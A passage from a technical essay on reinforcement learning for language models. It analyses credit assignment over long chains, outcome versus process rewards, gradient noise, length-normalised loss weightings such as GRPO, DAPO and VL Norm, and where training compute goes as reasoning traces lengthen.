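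Even when the reward is on target, the gradient may not be, because all the tokens in a rollout share the same reward. Still, the main reply seems right for models that start out competent. In the mathematics runs of Wei and colleagues, 800 updates with 4,096 rollouts each could deliver at most 3.3 million bits, or about 0.4 megabytes. That is far too little to teach a model English, but it may be plenty to teach a model that already knows algebra to check its signs.

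### Tracing an outcome back to a step

A failed rollout does not reveal which step caused the failure. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) treats finding that step as an inspection problem, like using a final test to work out which of a hundred production stages spoiled a silicon wafer.

Compare rollouts in which step $t$ was good with rollouts in which it was bad. Every later step blurs the difference, because some good starts go wrong and some bad ones recover. If a fraction $\eta$ of the difference survives each step, then $\eta^{H-t}$ survives to the end of an $H$-step chain. With $N$ rollouts and an initial difference of size $\Delta^2$, the trainer can judge steps up to a distance of about

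$$H_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(N\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

from the end. Emadi's example has 10,000 samples and $\Delta^2=0.2$. The limit is 47 steps if $\eta=0.85$ and 72 if $\eta=0.90$.

The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so ten times as many samples would add only 14 steps in the first case. Sampling more rollouts of the same prompt can help even less, because their outcomes tend to agree. If the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.25, a group of any size is worth at most four independent rollouts.

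This would explain a known problem with critics, which sometimes learn to predict nearly the same value for every early step. According to Emadi, that is the best possible prediction when the data contain almost no information about those steps.

How much this matters depends on $\eta$, and for a competent model the blurring may be slow. In the earlier 400-step chain, with 99 per cent reliability per step and where any error causes failure, a good first step leads to success 1.8 per cent of the time and a bad one never does. A couple of hundred rollouts would usually be enough to show the difference. That is far from exponential blow-up, but at 20,000 tokens per rollout, judging that one step takes about four million tokens.

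### When an outcome reward can replace process rewards

Emadi's result suggests that long chains need process rewards. But a year earlier, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from process rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon.

Their learner works *offline*, from a fixed stock of rollouts that some earlier policy wrote, each labelled only with its total reward. It proceeds in two stages. It searches a set of candidate functions for the one whose step-by-step rewards, added up, best match the recorded totals. Then it uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards and hands the completed data to any algorithm that expects them. Everything depends on how far the recovered rewards can mislead. If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward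 of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its expected reward according to the recovered function $\hat r$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled rollouts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate functions, and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant.

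Totals suffice, which is surprising because a recovered function might seem able to get every total right through errors that cancel, by being too generous early in the rollout and too strict later. The proof rules this out using the many different beginnings that lead to the same intermediate state and then continue in the same ways. If the error varied from one beginning to another, errors in the shared endings could not cancel it for all of them, and some totals would be wrong.

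The theorem mainly assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that the true step-reward function is among the candidates, and that the old policy covered the states and actions the new policy will visit. The constant $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures this *coverage*. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the old policy did.

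Coverage of single steps is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole rollouts. A rollout might consist of 100 two-way choices, where both options always lead back to the same state. If the old policy picks the better option half the time and the new one picks it 90 per cent of the time, the new policy is at most 1.8 times as likely as the old one to pick either option at each step. But it is $1.8^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{25}$, times as likely to pick the better option all 100 times. In earlier analyses of outcome rewards, the amount of data needed depended on the whole-rollout ratio, but in the analysis by Jia and colleagues it depends on the per-step ratio instead.

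For a language model, that advantage largely disappears, because the state is all the text so far and two different texts never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing a related token-level method, where the last state contains the whole rollout, so coverage of steps reduces to coverage of rollouts. Emadi groups texts by what they have established so far, so that two derivations of $x=5$ count as the same state, but this requires someone to supply the grouping.

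The polynomial factor is a problem even where the assumptions hold. To keep the error bound fixed, $N$ has to grow in proportion to $H^3$, so going from 10 steps to 400 multiplies the number of rollouts by 64,000. Each rollout is also 40 times as long, so the number of tokens grows by a factor of about 2.6 million. These figures come from an upper bound, and the true requirement could be much lower.

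Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the gap between learning from total rewards and learning from process rewards more tightly. In their setting, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the learner has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable total. Learning from totals alone takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts, and they prove that this many is enough and that fewer can fail. With process rewards, the known lower limit is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ comes from replacing $H$ step rewards with their total, since their hard case has predictable transitions, good coverage and only two actions per step.

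In complexity theory a factor of $H$ is cheap. For a 400-step chain it can mean, up to constants, 400 times as many rollouts.

### Sums and products

The reward for a mathematics answer is usually closer to a product over its steps than a sum of independent step rewards, because one bad step reduces it to zero. Ren and Xie also analyse this case and find that the polynomial guarantee no longer holds.

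The construction works like a combination lock. Each of $H$ steps has two options, one of them correct, and the reward is 1 only if every choice is correct. If the old policy chose at random, nearly every recorded rollout has a reward of 0, and a rollout with one wrong choice gets the same 0 as a rollout with many. Learning a policy whose success rate is within an eighth of the best achievable takes more than $2^{H-2}$ rollouts, which is about 262,000 for 20 steps and $3\times10^{29}$ for 100.

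Coverage of single steps is excellent in the lock, since the old policy tried each option half the time, but the reward is not a sum over steps. It becomes one if each state also records whether all the choices so far were right and the whole reward is given at the last step. But a random policy reaches step 100 with every choice right only about once in $2^{100}$ attempts, so coverage now worsens exponentially with the number of steps. Emadi likewise says that the theorem of Jia and colleagues does not apply to his setting, because coverage there worsens exponentially with the horizon.

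Reinforcement learning can work in practice because a pre-trained model doesn't choose at random. A model that is 99 per cent reliable at each step succeeds on a 400-step chain about once in 56 rollouts, while one that is 95 per cent reliable succeeds about once in 800 million. Whether outcome rewards can train a model on a long chain therefore depends heavily on how reliable the model is before reinforcement learning begins.

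Process rewards can also go wrong when every step must be right. If the trainer adds up the marks for individual steps, a 100-step chain whose steps are each 99 per cent reliable earns 99 points out of 100 on average, although only 37 per cent of such chains are entirely right. Emadi warns that this trains a model to write chains that are mostly correct and still fail. The suggested remedy is to start with the sum of the step marks, which is easier to learn from, and shift towards their product as the model improves.

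### How many chains the step labels save

Guo gives the most specific figure for the advantage of process rewards, though for a different learning task. The learner has to produce a *verifier*, a program that reads a finished chain and judges whether it is right. It trains either on chains with a label for every step or on chains with only a final label. Guo's theorem puts the ratio of training chains needed at

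$$\frac{N_{\text{outcome}}}{N_{\text{process}}}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". With the constant set to 1, step labels cut the number of chains by a factor of 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100. The intuition is a search for a hidden fault. With step labels, the learner sees which step went wrong. With final labels, it has to infer the position from patterns across many chains.

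The gap exists only if different models can reach the same answers by different intermediate steps, a condition Guo calls *chain non-redundancy*. If the answers determine the steps, the step labels give no extra information.

Guo's proof of the $n/\ln n$ factor is less secure than the formula suggests. The theorem gives an upper bound on the verifier's error under step labels and a lower bound under final labels. Both are proportional to $n$ divided by the number of chains, apart from logarithms, so their ratio is close to 1 when there are many more chains than steps. The $n/\ln n$ factor therefore has to come from the hidden-fault argument, which the main text only sketches.

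The experiment gives the formula some support. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training a verifier with final labels took 4.8 times as many chains as training with step labels. The formula gives 5.4 for the average chain of 14.3 steps, or 4.1 after a correction for mislabelled steps. But the experiment measured the ratio at only one average length, so it can't show how the ratio grows with length.

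Taken at face value, the separation is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, who showed that the gap between the two kinds of reward is at most polynomial in the horizon when their assumptions hold. Since $n/\ln n$ is smaller than $n$, a polynomial bound allows a factor of 21.7 at 100 steps, and it also allows the factor of $H$ that Ren and Xie found. There is no reason to expect the factors to match, because Jia and colleagues and Ren and Xie train a policy, while Guo trains a verifier. In a third setting, the learner tries to reproduce a fixed rule for choosing the next token. For this setting, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that the number of examples needed does not depend on length if each example shows the whole chain. With final answers alone, it can grow with length at almost any rate from constant to linear.

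Which method is cheaper depends on whether labels or rollouts are the main expense. Guo's sample counts are in chains, and a step-labelled chain of 20 steps needs 20 labels. Process supervision therefore needs about three times as many labels as final-answer supervision at 20 steps, and 4.6 times as many at 100. If people have to write the labels, final-answer supervision may still be cheaper. If the main expense is generating 20,000-token rollouts, there is a strong case for process supervision because it needs fewer of them, provided that the steps can be labelled cheaply.

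Outcome rewards can also teach a model to find faulty steps without any step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that judged solutions earned a reward only for the final verdict, but they still became better at locating the first wrong step. On records of agents' work, accuracy rose by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two models that write long reasoning and by 2.5 for one that does not.

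The gains on agent tasks were smaller and less even than in mathematics. A wrong mathematical answer usually contains a visibly wrong step, and checking the answer means finding that step. An agent can fail because it never opened the right file or stopped before gathering enough evidence, and then no single step is the mistake. Agent episodes include some of the longest rollouts in training, where developers most need an informative reward, but a single reward at the end may be least informative there.

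## Gradient measurements, and the loss weightings built on them

In theory, the variance of the policy gradient rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens in a trace. Checking this in a language model takes a lot of computation, because it requires a separate gradient for every response. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), which estimates expected rewards from a model's internal states, treats the exact calculation as impractical and uses a proxy based on the optimiser's running averages. Its experiment held the number of rollouts per update fixed and allowed responses of up to 32,680 tokens. The gradient was noisier when eight rollouts shared each prompt than when every rollout had its own, especially when the training problems were varied. GRPO can't avoid this extra noise, because it needs several rollouts per prompt to compute its group average.

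### 128 answers to one question

He and colleagues checked this directly on a small scale. They picked one mathematics question at random, had Qwen2.5-7B answer it 128 times, and computed each response's gradient, summed over its tokens. They used the average of the 128 gradients as an estimate of the expected gradient, then plotted each response's squared distance from that average against the response's length. In the last layer's query, key and value matrices, which control how each token draws on earlier ones, the squared distance rose roughly in proportion to length. They found the same pattern in the last layer for two more questions, and in a test of the 14th layer.

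The measurements cover three or four questions and two layers of one model. The result agrees with the theory, but length may not be the only cause of the trend. Each gradient is multiplied by the response's advantage, which depends on whether the answer was right. If the model solves a question 80 per cent of the time, GRPO's squared advantage is 0.25 for a right answer and 4 for a wrong one. If wrong answers are also longer, the squared distance would rise with length even if every token contributed the same noise.

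The experiment also can't give the noise scale, which requires the size of the mean gradient. *GradAlign* (2026), a method for choosing training problems by comparing gradients, gives a rough idea of how many responses are needed to estimate the mean gradient. With a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, two independent sets of similarity scores had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. An average over 128 responses is good enough for measuring how far each response's gradient is from the average, since each makes up less than a hundredth of it, but it is a poor estimate of the true gradient's direction.

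### Noise scales in the control tasks

Wei and colleagues could measure signal as well as noise in their small control tasks, which included Pendulum, with one control (the torque on a swinging pole), and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six. When they split the rollouts used for each reference gradient in half, the gradients from the two halves had a cosine similarity of at least 0.986. They computed GRPO's gradient with groups of 16 and without dividing by the standard deviation.

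The table lists their noise scales and the cosine that the theory's formula gives for a batch of 1,024 rollouts with perfect alignment (c = 1).

| Task | Horizon | Noise scale | Expected cosine at B = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 144 | 0.94 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1,949 | 0.59 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | 4,032 | 0.45 |
| Pendulum | 5 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Pendulum | 25 | 447 | 0.83 |
| Pendulum | 200 | 533 | 0.81 |

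For HalfCheetah at a horizon of 200, matching the shortest horizon's cosine of 0.94 would take a batch of about 28,700. Wei and colleagues fitted the formula at a batch size of 65,536 and used it to predict the cosines at smaller batches, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

Lengthening the horizon fortyfold, from 5 to 200 steps, raised the noise scale 28-fold in HalfCheetah and 41-fold in Pendulum, but the growth was not proportional throughout. Most of it came between 5 and 25 steps. From 25 to 200, an eightfold increase in horizon, the noise scale only doubled in HalfCheetah and rose by a fifth in Pendulum. The size of the true gradient also changed with the horizon, and its square grew thirtyfold in Pendulum. The Pendulum policies also came from runs with different batch sizes at each horizon.

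The variance of the plain estimator, with no baseline, fits the theory better. The statistics that Wei and colleagues report for HalfCheetah imply that it rose about 42-fold when the horizon grew 40-fold. So the evidence that variance grows in proportion to the horizon is fairly good, but the evidence that the noise scale does is weak. Noise also depended on the task, with HalfCheetah between 4 and 11 times as noisy as Pendulum at the same horizon.

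For language models, Wei and colleagues compared gradients only to choose a group size. At two points in one run, they compressed each response's gradient over all the weights of their 3-billion-parameter model into 65,536 numbers. In mathematics, groups of 16 came within 0.02 of the best cosine for GRPO at every batch size. The same technique could compare the gradients of short and long traces.

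### Four ways to average unequal responses

If gradient noise depends on length, then a batch of unequal responses contains some gradients that are much noisier than others. The trainer has to decide how much weight to give each one. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of response $i$, summed over its $L_i$ tokens and multiplied by its advantage. Ignoring the limits on how far one update can move the model, the common methods all compute $\hat g=\sum_i x_i g_i$ and differ in the weights $x_i$:

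- GRPO averages over each response's tokens and then over the $G$ responses, so $x_i=\dfrac{1}{G\,L_i}$.
- DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, divides by the total number of tokens: $x_i=\dfrac{1}{\sum_j L_j}$.
- Dr. GRPO divides by a constant $M$, usually the length cap: $x_i=\dfrac{1}{G\,M}$.
- VL Norm, which He and colleagues proposed, uses $x_i=\dfrac{1}{M}\,\dfrac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j L_j^{-\alpha}}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

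VL Norm follows from the standard statistical problem of combining several measurements of one quantity when some are noisier than others. Suppose the responses are independent and response $i$ has variance $V L_i$. Their sum with weights $x_i$ then has variance $V\sum_i L_i x_i^2$. Minimising this variance with the weights summing to $1/M$ gives weights proportional to $1/L_i$, which is the case $\alpha=1$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives Dr. GRPO's weights.

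For example, a group might contain four responses of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Scaling each method's weights to add up to one allows a fair comparison of the methods' noise.

| Weighting | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, and VL Norm with α = 1 | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% | 267V |
| VL Norm with α = 0.75 | 46% | 28% | 16% | 10% | 275V |
| DAPO, Dr. GRPO, and VL Norm with α = 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 469V |

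Under equal weights, the 4,000-token response produces more than half of the variance. Inverse-length weights cut the total variance by 43 per cent, about as much as making the batch 1.76 times as large would. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes Dr. GRPO as reducing length bias but making the gradient noisier.

GRPO and VL Norm with α = 1 share a row because their weights are in the same proportions, so only the overall size of their gradients differs. If every response doubles in length, the weights of GRPO and DAPO halve, while those of Dr. GRPO and VL Norm stay the same. He and colleagues argue that GRPO's updates therefore shrink as the model learns to write longer traces, and that this slows training. But optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel slow changes in gradient size. In He and colleagues' published code, VL Norm's normalising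 sum runs over all the responses that the loss function receives at once. With α = 1, this gives GRPO's gradient multiplied by a single number, so there is little theoretical reason to expect a difference between the two.

### VL Norm in training

He and colleagues compared the weightings on CountDown, in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and on mathematics, with test problems from four sets. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on batches of 1,280 responses, ten per prompt, and used the same advantage formula for every method. They set α to 1 for CountDown and 0.75 for mathematics. The scores below are average accuracies, in per cent, at each run's best checkpoint.

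| Task, model and length cap | VL Norm | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown, 3B, 3,072 | 84.7 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 |
| CountDown, 3B, 8,192 | 89.8 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 81.9 |
| CountDown, 7B, 3,072 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 |
| Mathematics, 3B, 3,072 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics, 3B, 8,192 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics, 7B, 3,072 | 59.2 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

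VL Norm came first in five of the six settings. On CountDown, the ranking below it matches the noise calculation, with GRPO ahead of the two equal weightings. Training was also steadier with VL Norm, which He and colleagues measured by correlating the test score with the number of steps. The correlation was at least 0.948 for VL Norm in every setting, but as low as 0.652 for GRPO and 0.134 for Dr. GRPO's weighting. In a separate CountDown test with the 3-billion-parameter model, DAPO reached 86.6 per cent after 1,000 steps with its own weighting. With VL Norm instead, it reached that score in 375 steps and peaked at 91.3 per cent.

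VL Norm's lead over GRPO is harder to interpret. If gradient noise were the cause, the lead should widen with longer traces. Instead, raising the length cap from 3,072 to 8,192 narrowed it from 3.6 points to 2.4 on CountDown and from 0.8 to 0.2 on mathematics. He and colleagues report one score per setting and chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test problems, so gaps of under a point mean little. The choice of α matters as much as the method, since with α = 1 the smaller model scored 50.6 on mathematics, slightly below GRPO. I think the CountDown results are good evidence against equal weights on that task but weak evidence that VL Norm improves on GRPO.

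### Is the estimate unbiased?

He and colleagues also claim that VL Norm is unbiased for every α, meaning that its average over many batches is the true policy gradient times a constant. Their proof takes each $g_i$ to average to the true gradient $\nabla J$, takes the weights outside the average, and uses the fact that they sum to $1/M$:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i x_i g_i\Big]=\sum_i x_i\,\mathbb E[g_i]=\frac{1}{M}\nabla J.$$

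The first step is valid only if the weights are fixed numbers. But $x_i$ depends on the length $L_i$, which is determined by the same sampled tokens as $g_i$ and the reward. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the two factors are uncorrelated. The proof therefore holds only if short and long responses have the same expected gradient, which is not true in general.

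An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model's first token commits it, with equal probability, to one of three approaches:

- a quick guess, 500 tokens long, that is right 40 per cent of the time;
- a careful solution, 4,000 tokens long, that is right 90 per cent of the time;
- a rambling attempt, also 4,000 tokens long, that is right 50 per cent of the time.

The average success rate is 60 per cent, so the expected advantages are −0.2, +0.3 and −0.1. The true gradient makes the careful solution more likely and the other two less likely.

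With α = 1, each guess counts eight times as much as each of the other responses. If the guess has weight 1, the weighted advantages are −0.2, +0.0375 and −0.0125. The probabilities of the three approaches must add up to one, so the gradient depends on how far each weighted advantage is from their average, −0.058. The differences are −0.142, +0.096 and +0.046. Training therefore makes the rambling attempt, the last of the three, more likely even though it does worse than average, because some of the probability that the guess loses goes to it.

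Assuming a batch large enough that the normalising sum hardly varies, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.79 here, and increasing the batch size would not raise it. GRPO has the same bias because its relative weights are the same. Dr. GRPO avoids the bias by using constant weights, so VL Norm is unbiased in general only at α = 0, where it no longer reduces the variance.

Like bootstrapping from a critic, inverse-length weighting therefore lowers the noise but may also lower the highest achievable alignment, so it should help most with small batches. The bias vanishes when length is unrelated to the expected gradient. *COPC* treats length as random rather than fixed in its variance formula, by counting a response that has ended as contributing zeros up to the cap.

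### When wrong answers run long

The severity of the bias depends on how length and correctness are related in real training. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be considerably longer than right ones when GRPO trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In that case, GRPO gives each token of a long wrong answer a small penalty and each token of a short right answer a large reward.

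Dividing each response's loss by its length can make traces shorter or longer, depending on how often the model succeeds. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that this division favours short responses among the right answers. Among the wrong ones it penalises short responses most, which steers the model towards longer failures. Traces should therefore get shorter when the success rate is high and longer when it is low.

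The model in *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) writes out the objects it finds in crowded images, so its output grows with the number of objects. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, and GRPO's averaging pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects. The developers switched to Dr. GRPO's constant.

*HISPO* (2026) notes that DAPO's rule of averaging over all tokens gives longer-than-average responses more of the total gradient than GRPO does. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect when incorrect responses are longer than correct ones. Suppose that in the group of four, the 500- and 1,000-token responses are correct and the 2,000- and 4,000-token responses are incorrect. The correct responses then have an advantage of +1 and the incorrect ones −1, and under DAPO's rule the update includes 6,000 tokens from incorrect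 responses and 1,500 from correct ones. *Balanced Aggregation* instead averages over tokens separately within the correct and incorrect responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. In this example, each set gets a weight of one half, and tokens within a set count equally.

They present the four-to-one ratio as a bias, and in their measurements the loss under token averaging drifts far above zero. Both follow from the lengths alone. At the start of an update, the loss is minus the average advantage per token, which in this group is (6,000 − 1,500)/7,500 = 0.6. A loss of 0.6 indicates that the failures are longer, not that the gradient points the wrong way. The basic unbiased formula also gives every token equal weight. The imbalance could still make training less stable.

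Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a cap of 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B with a cap of 8,192, each on two sets of problems, and report average accuracy on six benchmarks. At the last step, Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6 and 43.5 per cent with token averaging, 44.8 and 46.1 with GRPO's averaging, and 47.0 and 46.4 with the balanced rule. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the balanced rule gained little, and the better of the two standard rules depended on the problem set. They attribute the difference between the models partly to response length, which varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This hurts GRPO's averaging because that rule reduces the weight of long responses. They say Qwen3-1.7B also had a wider gap between right and wrong answers, which hurts token averaging.

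Liu and colleagues found a stronger length effect in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates per response instead of per token. GSPO also divides by length, and its limit discards more wrong responses than right ones, so the right responses dominate the update and the short ones among them count most. When they trained the same vision-language model with both methods, its responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data prevented the shrinkage under GSPO, so the loss was not the only cause.

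Their fix multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by up to 2.9 points over GSPO for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 6.9 points for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. He and colleagues gained by giving long responses less weight, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because GSPO's lopsided discarding makes the division by length more harmful than it is in GRPO, where Liu and colleagues consider the effect minor. They would conflict only if equal weights also beat inverse-length weights under GRPO's limits with a cap that high.

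### A fixed number of tokens per update

All these rules set the weights within a batch, but the total number of tokens also changes from one update to the next. *Ring-lite* (2025), a report on a 16.8-billion-parameter model, links fluctuating response lengths to spikes in the gradient's size, after which the reward collapsed and did not recover. The developers' solution, C3PO, gives every update a fixed token budget Φ. After computing the advantages, the trainer adds whole responses to the update until their combined length reaches Φ, then divides the summed gradient by Φ. Their budget was 409,600 tokens, with a cap of 24,576 tokens per response, so an update could contain as few as 17 responses.

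Under the same assumptions as for VL Norm, the variance of such an update is $V/\Phi$ whatever the lengths, which would explain the calmer gradients. The signal does not stay constant, however. With an average length of $\bar L$, the update contains about $\Phi/\bar L$ responses, and its mean is $\nabla J/\bar L$. The variance relative to the squared mean is therefore

$$\frac{V\,\bar L^{2}}{\Phi\,\|\nabla J\|^{2}},$$

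which grows with the square of the length. The budget holds 819 responses of 500 tokens but only about 20 of 20,000. With the illustrative noise scales of 1,000 and 40,000 used earlier for these two lengths, the expected cosine falls from 0.67 to 0.02. A fixed token budget steadies the size of the update, but as traces lengthen it makes the direction worse faster than a fixed number of responses would. To keep the same cosine, the budget would have to grow with the square of the length.

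In training curves for the Ring-lite model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, response length, gradient size and reward were all steadier with C3PO than with GRPO. Besides length, earlier training may also have contributed to the collapses. Both models had first been trained to imitate long traces, and with more passes over those examples, their token choices became less varied and the reward collapsed sooner. Reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's average score by 11.0 points after three passes, but by 0.1 after nine. The developers therefore also chose starting models whose token choices were still varied, and rewarded variety during training.

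The benefit to the hardware is more certain. Long responses slow down an update and short ones leave processors underused, while a constant number of tokens makes the time per update predictable.

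## Timing measurements: where the compute goes as traces lengthen

A constant token count steadies the weight update, but in most published timings the update is the smaller part of the bill. Gholipour and colleagues divide a training step into four phases: generating the rollouts, scoring them, updating the weights, and sending the new weights back to the machines that generate text. If each phase waits for the one before, a step takes

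$$T_{\text{step}}=T_{\text{generate}}+T_{\text{score}}+T_{\text{update}}+T_{\text{transfer}}.$$

Trace length hardly affects transfer time, which depends on the size of the model. Scoring a mathematics answer is quick regardless of how long the reasoning was, although running tests on a program takes longer. Generation and the update both process every token the model writes. A batch of $P$ prompts with $G$ rollouts each has size $B = P\times G$, and if traces average $L$ tokens, it contains $P\times G\times L$ tokens. A batch of 128 prompts with eight rollouts each contains 512,000 tokens if traces average 500 tokens, and about 20.5 million if they average 20,000.

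### Writing one token at a time

Generation and the update process the same text, but generation is slower because the model produces each trace one token at a time, with a pass through the whole network for each token. During the update the text already exists, so the network can process all the positions of a trace in parallel. In the baseline run of *The Markovian Thinker*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a cap of 24,000 tokens, eight H100 GPUs took 170 seconds to generate 1,024 rollouts and 70 seconds to run the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each GPU generated about 6,000 tokens per second, which implies an average rollout of about 8,000 tokens, a third of the cap.

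Memory traffic causes much of the delay. For every new token, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them. Generating many traces at once reduces the reads per token, because one read of the weights serves them all. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that even then GPU utilisation peaked near 80 per cent at the start of generation and dropped as traces finished.

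### Why cost grows faster than length

Language models choose each token by *attention*, a calculation that compares the current position with every earlier one. Token $i$ of a trace that follows a $C$-token prompt has about $C+i$ positions to look back on, so a trace of $L$ tokens needs

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}(C+i)=LC+\tfrac12 L(L+1)$$

comparisons. With a 200-token prompt, that is about 225,000 for the 500-token algebra solution and 204 million for the 20,000-token one. The longer trace has forty times the text and needs about 900 times the comparisons.

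Wu and colleagues extend this to a whole training step. Up to a constant, the compute for generation is

$$P\cdot G\cdot L\,(C+L),$$

and they treat the backward pass as multiplying it by a fixed factor. Once traces are much longer than the prompt, the cost approaches $P\cdot G\cdot L^2$, so doubling the length quadruples it.

The formula leaves out the layers that do the same work for every token, and these account for most of the compute on shorter traces. *The Markovian Thinker* compares ordinary generation with a method that never reads more than 8,000 tokens at once but processes each token about twice. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary generation can need fewer operations below about 32,000 tokens, but at a million tokens it needs 17 times as many as the other method. So as traces lengthen from 500 to 20,000 tokens, the number of operations for a small model should grow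 by a factor much closer to 40 than to 900.

Memory can slow generation well before that. The GPU stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a *KV cache* (for "keys" and "values") so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Each trace's cache grows in proportion to $C+L$, so if traces double in length, about half as many fit side by side in the GPU's fixed memory. Each pass through the network then yields half as many tokens in roughly the same time, and there are twice as many tokens to write, so generation takes about four times as long. This assumes that the cache fills the memory, which may not happen with short traces.

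Token generation slows as traces lengthen, though less than in the theoretical worst case. Wu and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model generated fewer tokens per second as its token budget rose. *The Markovian Thinker* reports 8,500 tokens per second on each GPU when the context stayed below 8,000 tokens, and 6,000 when it could grow to 24,000. It also estimates that training with traces averaging about 94,000 tokens would take 27 months on one H100 GPU. The baseline with the 24,000-token limit took about 0.76 months for 1,000 steps. If the estimate also covers 1,000 steps, traces about 12 times as long on average take about 36 times as much GPU time. Linear growth would give 12 times and quadratic growth about 140.

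Some systems shrink the KV cache or store the weights at lower precision during generation. Gholipour and colleagues point out that this changes the model's token probabilities, so the trainer has to correct for the mismatch.

### Adding the noise

These figures are for a fixed number of rollouts. Longer traces also give noisier gradients, so matching the precision of shorter traces takes more rollouts. In the earlier example, it took 40 times as many rollouts, each 40 times as long, so the batch grew 1,600-fold, from 500,000 tokens to 800 million.

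At 6,000 tokens per second on each of eight GPUs, generating the short batch takes about 10 seconds and the long one about 4.6 hours. For 1,000 updates on long batches, generation alone would take more than six months.

The 1,600-fold figure assumes that every token adds the same amount of noise, that the mean gradient keeps its size as traces lengthen, and that rollouts are independent. It also assumes that every token takes the same amount of compute, which understates the compute that long traces need, for the reasons above.

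Real runs use less compute than this, chiefly because trainers accept less precise gradients. Wei and colleagues trained their terminal agent on at most 2,048 rollouts per update, half the largest batch in their much shorter mathematics runs. With batches of that size, the gradient in the example would be mostly noise. The updates still point toward higher reward on average, and over many small updates the random errors partly cancel while the useful component adds up. Each update makes less progress, but training can still work.

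The noise may also grow less than the example assumes, because tokens the model was almost certain to write add little to it. Actual traces are also much shorter than their cap.

### How much of a step goes on generation

Gholipour and colleagues measured the phases themselves, then compared their results with figures of roughly 70, 85 and over 90 per cent from earlier work. Gao and colleagues measured the 70 per cent by timing a 14-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task. The 85 per cent comes from *Taming the Long-Tail* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reports measurements from its own training runs. One source for the figure of over 90 per cent is *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), which took it from the paper on OpenRLHF, an open-source training framework, instead of measuring it.

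| Source | Set-up | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | 32B model, base workload | 49% of step time |
| Gholipour and colleagues | same prompts, longer outputs | 58% of step time |
| Gao and colleagues | 14B model, 16,000-token cap | 72% (mathematics), 66% (code), 71% (answers graded by a model) |
| *The Markovian Thinker* | 1.5B model, 24,000-token cap | 68% of step time |
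| Hu and colleagues | their own recorded runs | about 85% of step time |
| Wei and colleagues | 4B terminal agent, 65,536-token context | about 80% of GPU-hours |

Most rows differ in model, hardware and software, so the table as a whole does not show how timing changes with trace length. Only the two rows from Gholipour and colleagues keep everything but length fixed. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO for 60 steps on 16 Ascend processors, using prompt and output lengths from a log of production traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud. For the second workload, they scaled up the output lengths to imitate extended reasoning. The lengths therefore do not come from a model learning to solve problems, and 60 steps is a short stretch of training.

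The last row uses a different measure. Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time that each part of the system needs when generation and updates overlap. They did not count the CPU time spent running the agent's commands, which would add to the compute needed for each rollout.

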